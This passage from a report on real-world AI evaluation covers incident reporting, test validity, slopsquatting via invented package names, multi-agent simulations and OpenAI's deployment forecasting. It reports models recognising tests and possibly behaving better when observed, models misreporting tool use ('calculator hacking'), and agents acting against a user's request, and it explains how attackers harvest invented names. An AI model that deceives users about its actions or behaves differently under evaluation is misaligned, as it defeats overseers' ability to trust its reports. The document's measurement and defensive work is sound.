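The laws cover some harm to outsiders. An agent breaking into another company's systems could count as a security breach or a loss of control. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so large numbers of fake sexual images might qualify. But Mengesha and colleagues say the definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. None of the three laws requires anyone to report forty thousand near-identical reviews, a recipe site's lost readers or a travel site's higher server bill.

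Researchers may not see the reports either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and neither state law requires public disclosure. A regulator could release monthly totals by type of harm without naming companies, which would give researchers data that doesn't depend on news coverage. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, which could bring in reports from outsiders whose losses no company knows about.

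## Checking laboratory tests against real use

Incident reports usually arrive after someone has been harmed. Laboratory tests can give earlier warning, but only if their results hold in real use. Researchers can check this by using a test to forecast what will happen after a model is released, then comparing the forecast with what they measure.

### Four kinds of validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s to mean how well a cue predicts something that a person can't observe directly. For example, dark clouds are a cue to rain, and their ecological validity is the correlation between the two in the place where the person lives. The term now refers more broadly to a test's resemblance to real conditions. This is closer to what Brunswik called representative design, which meant testing people in a fair sample of the situations they face.

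In Brunswik's sense, a test score is itself a cue, and what matters is how well it predicts events after release. Researchers now call this predictive validity. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, also discuss external and consequential validity. A test that counts invented software packages could fall short on all four:

| Kind of validity | Question | How the test could fall short |
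| --- | --- | --- |
| Ecological | Does the test resemble real conditions of use? | It uses tidy questions, while programmers paste in half-finished code |
| External | Do the results hold for other people, settings and times? | Results for the Python language don't hold for JavaScript |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast a later outcome? | Models with better scores lead to just as many bad installations |
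| Consequential | What happens later when people use the system? | The test stops at the code and misses the stolen passwords |

People who design exams often use "consequential validity" for the effects of the exam itself, such as teachers teaching to the test. Schwartz and Waters use the term for the effects of the AI system.

An unrealistic test can still predict real outcomes well. An optician's chart looks nothing like a motorway at night, but it identifies people who will struggle to read road signs. Realism is a reason to expect a test to predict well, but only comparing its results with real outcomes can confirm that it does.

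### Good scores that didn't carry over

Besides the warm-sounding models that made more errors, Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The summary gives no failure rate, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how common they are.

In a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. AI models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people who used any other source they liked. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the result still matters for testing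 because neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often recognised tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py".

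That experiment measured whether the model could spot a test when asked, not whether it thought about being tested while working. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Recognising a test matters most when a model might behave better under observation, as in a test of whether an agent cheats. It probably matters less for invented package names, since a model that knew a name was wrong would have little reason to give it to a real user.

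### What controlled tests do better

Causes are hard to identify from real use. If one model's users install more bad packages than another's, that model may be worse, or its users may be less experienced. In a laboratory, researchers can ask both models the same questions. They can also repeat the measurement, or recheck old answers when somebody finds a mistake in the method.

Tests can also catch a fault before it harms anyone. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose reviewers scored its AI agents out of 10 on a pre-release channel. The average fell from 8.50 in mid-May to 2.92 in the week of 29 June, while scores for the version in public use stayed flat. The engineers undid a change and the fault never reached the public, although there is no record of whether the scores prompted them to act.

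Testers still need deliberately difficult tests to find rare catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%, so testers have to create the dangerous situation themselves.

### From an invented package name to an installation

Programmers install packages of ready-made software from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Security researchers use the term "slopsquatting" for an attack in which someone registers a package name that a model has invented.

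In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. The team's later summary, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), reports that about 45% of the invented names came back every time someone repeated the question. An attacker can therefore learn which names to register by asking ordinary programming questions.

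In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions used invented names, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

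These rates depend a good deal on the method. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates about a quarter higher because they relied on an outdated list of packages and counted some correct code as an error. Spracklen and colleagues also asked models to list packages that might help, while Churilov took names only from install commands and code. Part of any improvement since 2024 could therefore come from the change in method. The choice of models matters even more. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some very small.

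The choice of questions also affects the measured rate. The five models Churilov tested invented 2.3% and 3.1% of the packages they named on two sets of questions from Stack Overflow, but 4.8% and 5.4% on two sets written by a language model. Churilov treats the lower figures as a minimum for real use, which is justified only if real requests are at least as difficult as the Stack Overflow questions. A developer could check this against its logs.

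An invention rate is one of several numbers needed to estimate harm. The calculation below covers one month, and its first and last figures are assumptions.

| Link | Figure | Number remaining | Who can measure it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers containing code | 100 million | 100 million | The developer, from usage logs |
| Answers with an invented package name | 2.5% | 2.5 million | A laboratory |
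| Answers whose invented name a hostile party has registered | 0.04% | 1,000 | A package registry, using a laboratory's list of names |
| Answers that lead to an installation | 10% | 100 | A package registry, or a trial with real programmers |

The 0.04% comes from Churilov's check of 2,282 invented names about six months after the test. Someone had registered 25 of them, and one had carried malware that npm later removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. If all 22 were malicious too, the share would be about 1% and the total about 2,500 installations instead of 100. Using the lowest and highest of the five models' invention rates would only change the total to about 90 and 140.

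Counting names also gives common and rare inventions equal weight, although an attacker would prefer a common one. The five models had 104 invented names in common, which make up less than 5% of all invented names but 42% of the mentions of such names. Each accounts for an average of 0.4% of those mentions, so registering a single well-chosen name could raise the total to about 1,000 installations. The registries' rules prevent outsiders from using some of these names, so a realistic estimate requires the registries' cooperation.

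Publishing a list of invented names might help attackers. Churilov's list of the 104 names was accidentally public for about six months, and one of them was registered in that time, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others. Both rates are about 1%, but the sample was too small to reliably detect anything but a large increase, such as a rise to about 10%.

Download counts overstate real installations because security scanners and other automated programs download every new package. The security company Aikido, in *npx confusion unclaimed package names*, puts these automated downloads at 60 to 100 for each version, so a package with three versions could have 300 downloads and no real users. In Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, a researcher registered a hallucinated npm package name before an attacker could. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over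 the next five days, a period in which such packages normally have none. Aikido attributes the 12 to AI agents following instructions that contained the name.

A registry can observe the danger even earlier, because its server returns an error whenever someone tries to install a package that doesn't exist. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) explains that anyone who reads the logs of these errors can learn which names are worth registering, which is why people have called the logs "toxic waste". A registry could keep the logs private and publish only the total number of attempts to install names on a laboratory's list.

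Registry data would also correct a flaw in the simplest laboratory test. If the test counts a name as invented only when it is missing from the registry, the model's score improves when an attacker registers that name. Churilov avoids this by checking whether each package existed when the model named it. Even so, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. npm had replaced the malware under 13 of those names with placeholders, so a count of missing packages would leave them out.

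A malicious package first harms the person who installs it, usually the model's user. The harm becomes an externality when the malware steals data from that person's customers or gets into software that the person publishes. Estimating that loss would require a fifth link, the number of outsiders harmed per installation, which neither laboratory tests nor registry data can measure.

### Adding people to the test

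The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is developing trials that combine laboratory control with ordinary users. Under the plan that Schwartz and Waters set out in March 2026, thousands of people would use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks and describe what they did with the answers, including when they ignored them or gave up. A program would run the same tasks without people, so researchers could compare the two to see how much the outcome depends on the user. FRAME would then turn the results into regular indicators, such as how much work people had to redo.

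A similar trial could measure how often programmers install invented packages. Researchers would set up a private registry, place harmless packages in it under invented names, and ask programmers to build something with a chatbot's help. If 40 of 400 programmers installed an invented package, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. Participants might be less careful on a borrowed computer than on their own, so the rate in real use could be lower.

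However, FRAME's participants are users, so its trials can provide only indirect evidence of losses to other people. Schwartz and Waters plan to study wider social effects by repeating the trials over time, but the participants would still not include people whose websites lose readers to AI answers.

### Simulating many agents

Agents working for different users can harm other people when they compete for the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking. In each scenario, the researchers compared one agent acting for all the users with a group of agents that each acted for one user.

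On average, separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four settings. In the shared-budget setting, agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could exchange messages, while a single agent achieved 64%. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured this request about twice as often as a group did. In 65% to 77% of group runs, depending on the model, at least one agent acted against it.

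In the clinic scenarios, an outsider could lose an appointment. The calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment, and the agents succeeded only if they also rebooked that person. Groups running Opus 5 succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call, the groups' success rate rose to 95.3%. They could test this remedy only because they could rerun the same morning at the clinic.

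The simulation does not show how often such conflicts occur. Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios so that the agents could not satisfy everyone, and a clinic with open appointments would have less trouble. The simulated users also can't interrupt an agent or call the receptionist. Each reported result is for a single model, while agents at a real clinic might come from several companies. A researcher would therefore need real booking records to estimate the number of missed appointments from the difference in success rates.

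### How close one developer's forecasts came

OpenAI has published a study comparing forecasts of a model's behaviour with its behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. The team later ran the same grader on the newer model's real conversations. The study covers four releases and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

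For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the real rates. However, it used a method that it had improved after the model's release, and its analysis of the other three releases was entirely retrospective.

Across three releases, the forecasts using recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When a rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This is good evidence that more realistic tests can predict better.

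The forecasts were less impressive when compared with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of them. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The team attributes the error to differences between the simulated and real software, which it says it has since addressed.

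In this design, the forecast could match the measured rate and still be wrong, because both numbers depend on the same grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, the forecast and the later measurement might both be 10 failures per 100,000 conversations when the true rate was 20 both times. People would need to check a random sample of the real conversations to find the error.

Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed. In a further experiment with about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, the team had a model imitate the replies of the agents' tools. When this model had a copy of the original code and similar aids, a second model shown a real and a simulated session did no better than chance at picking the real one.

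Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made this way were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average. OpenAI calculates that with 100,000 of these conversations, a behaviour has to occur in roughly 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Both sides of OpenAI's comparison cover only what happens up to the model's reply. Checking a forecast of harm to outsiders would require records held by someone other than OpenAI.

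### Predict, measure, compare and revise

Invented package names would be a good first case for such a check, because the registries already record attempts to install them. A developer and a registry could proceed as follows:

1. Before release, the developer tests the model on a random sample of real coding requests, with the users' permission. It records the names the model invents and forecasts how many attempts to install them the registry will receive in the first month, with a range.
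2. The developer gives the registry the list in private. The main forecast uses names that no other major model invents, since the registry can't tell which model suggested a shared one. The list also includes similar names that no model suggests, to show how many attempts come from typing errors and scanners.
3. The registry counts attempts for a month before release and a month after. The developer supplies the number of coding answers in each month.
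4. An outside researcher compares the count with the forecast and with the assumption that nothing would change. All three parties agree beforehand how large an error would require a new test.
5. The researcher traces any large error to a link in the chain, and the developer revises that part of the test before the next release.

Suppose the developer forecasts 50,000 attempts to install invented packages and the registry counts 150,000, three times as many. If a sample of real answers contains invented names twice as often as the test answers did, the test questions were unrealistic, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.5 must come from more use than expected or from people installing the packages more readily. The number of coding answers would help to separate these two causes.

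The third step needs that number because a raw count could rise just because use increased. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with self-driving cars. California collected reports on how often test drivers took over from the software, but companies tested on different routes and in different conditions, so fewer takeovers did not mean a safer car. Crash reports have a similar weakness when nobody knows how far the cars drove.

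When revising the test, the developer should keep some of the old questions unchanged. If all the questions change with every release, a fall in the invention rate could come from a better model or from easier questions.
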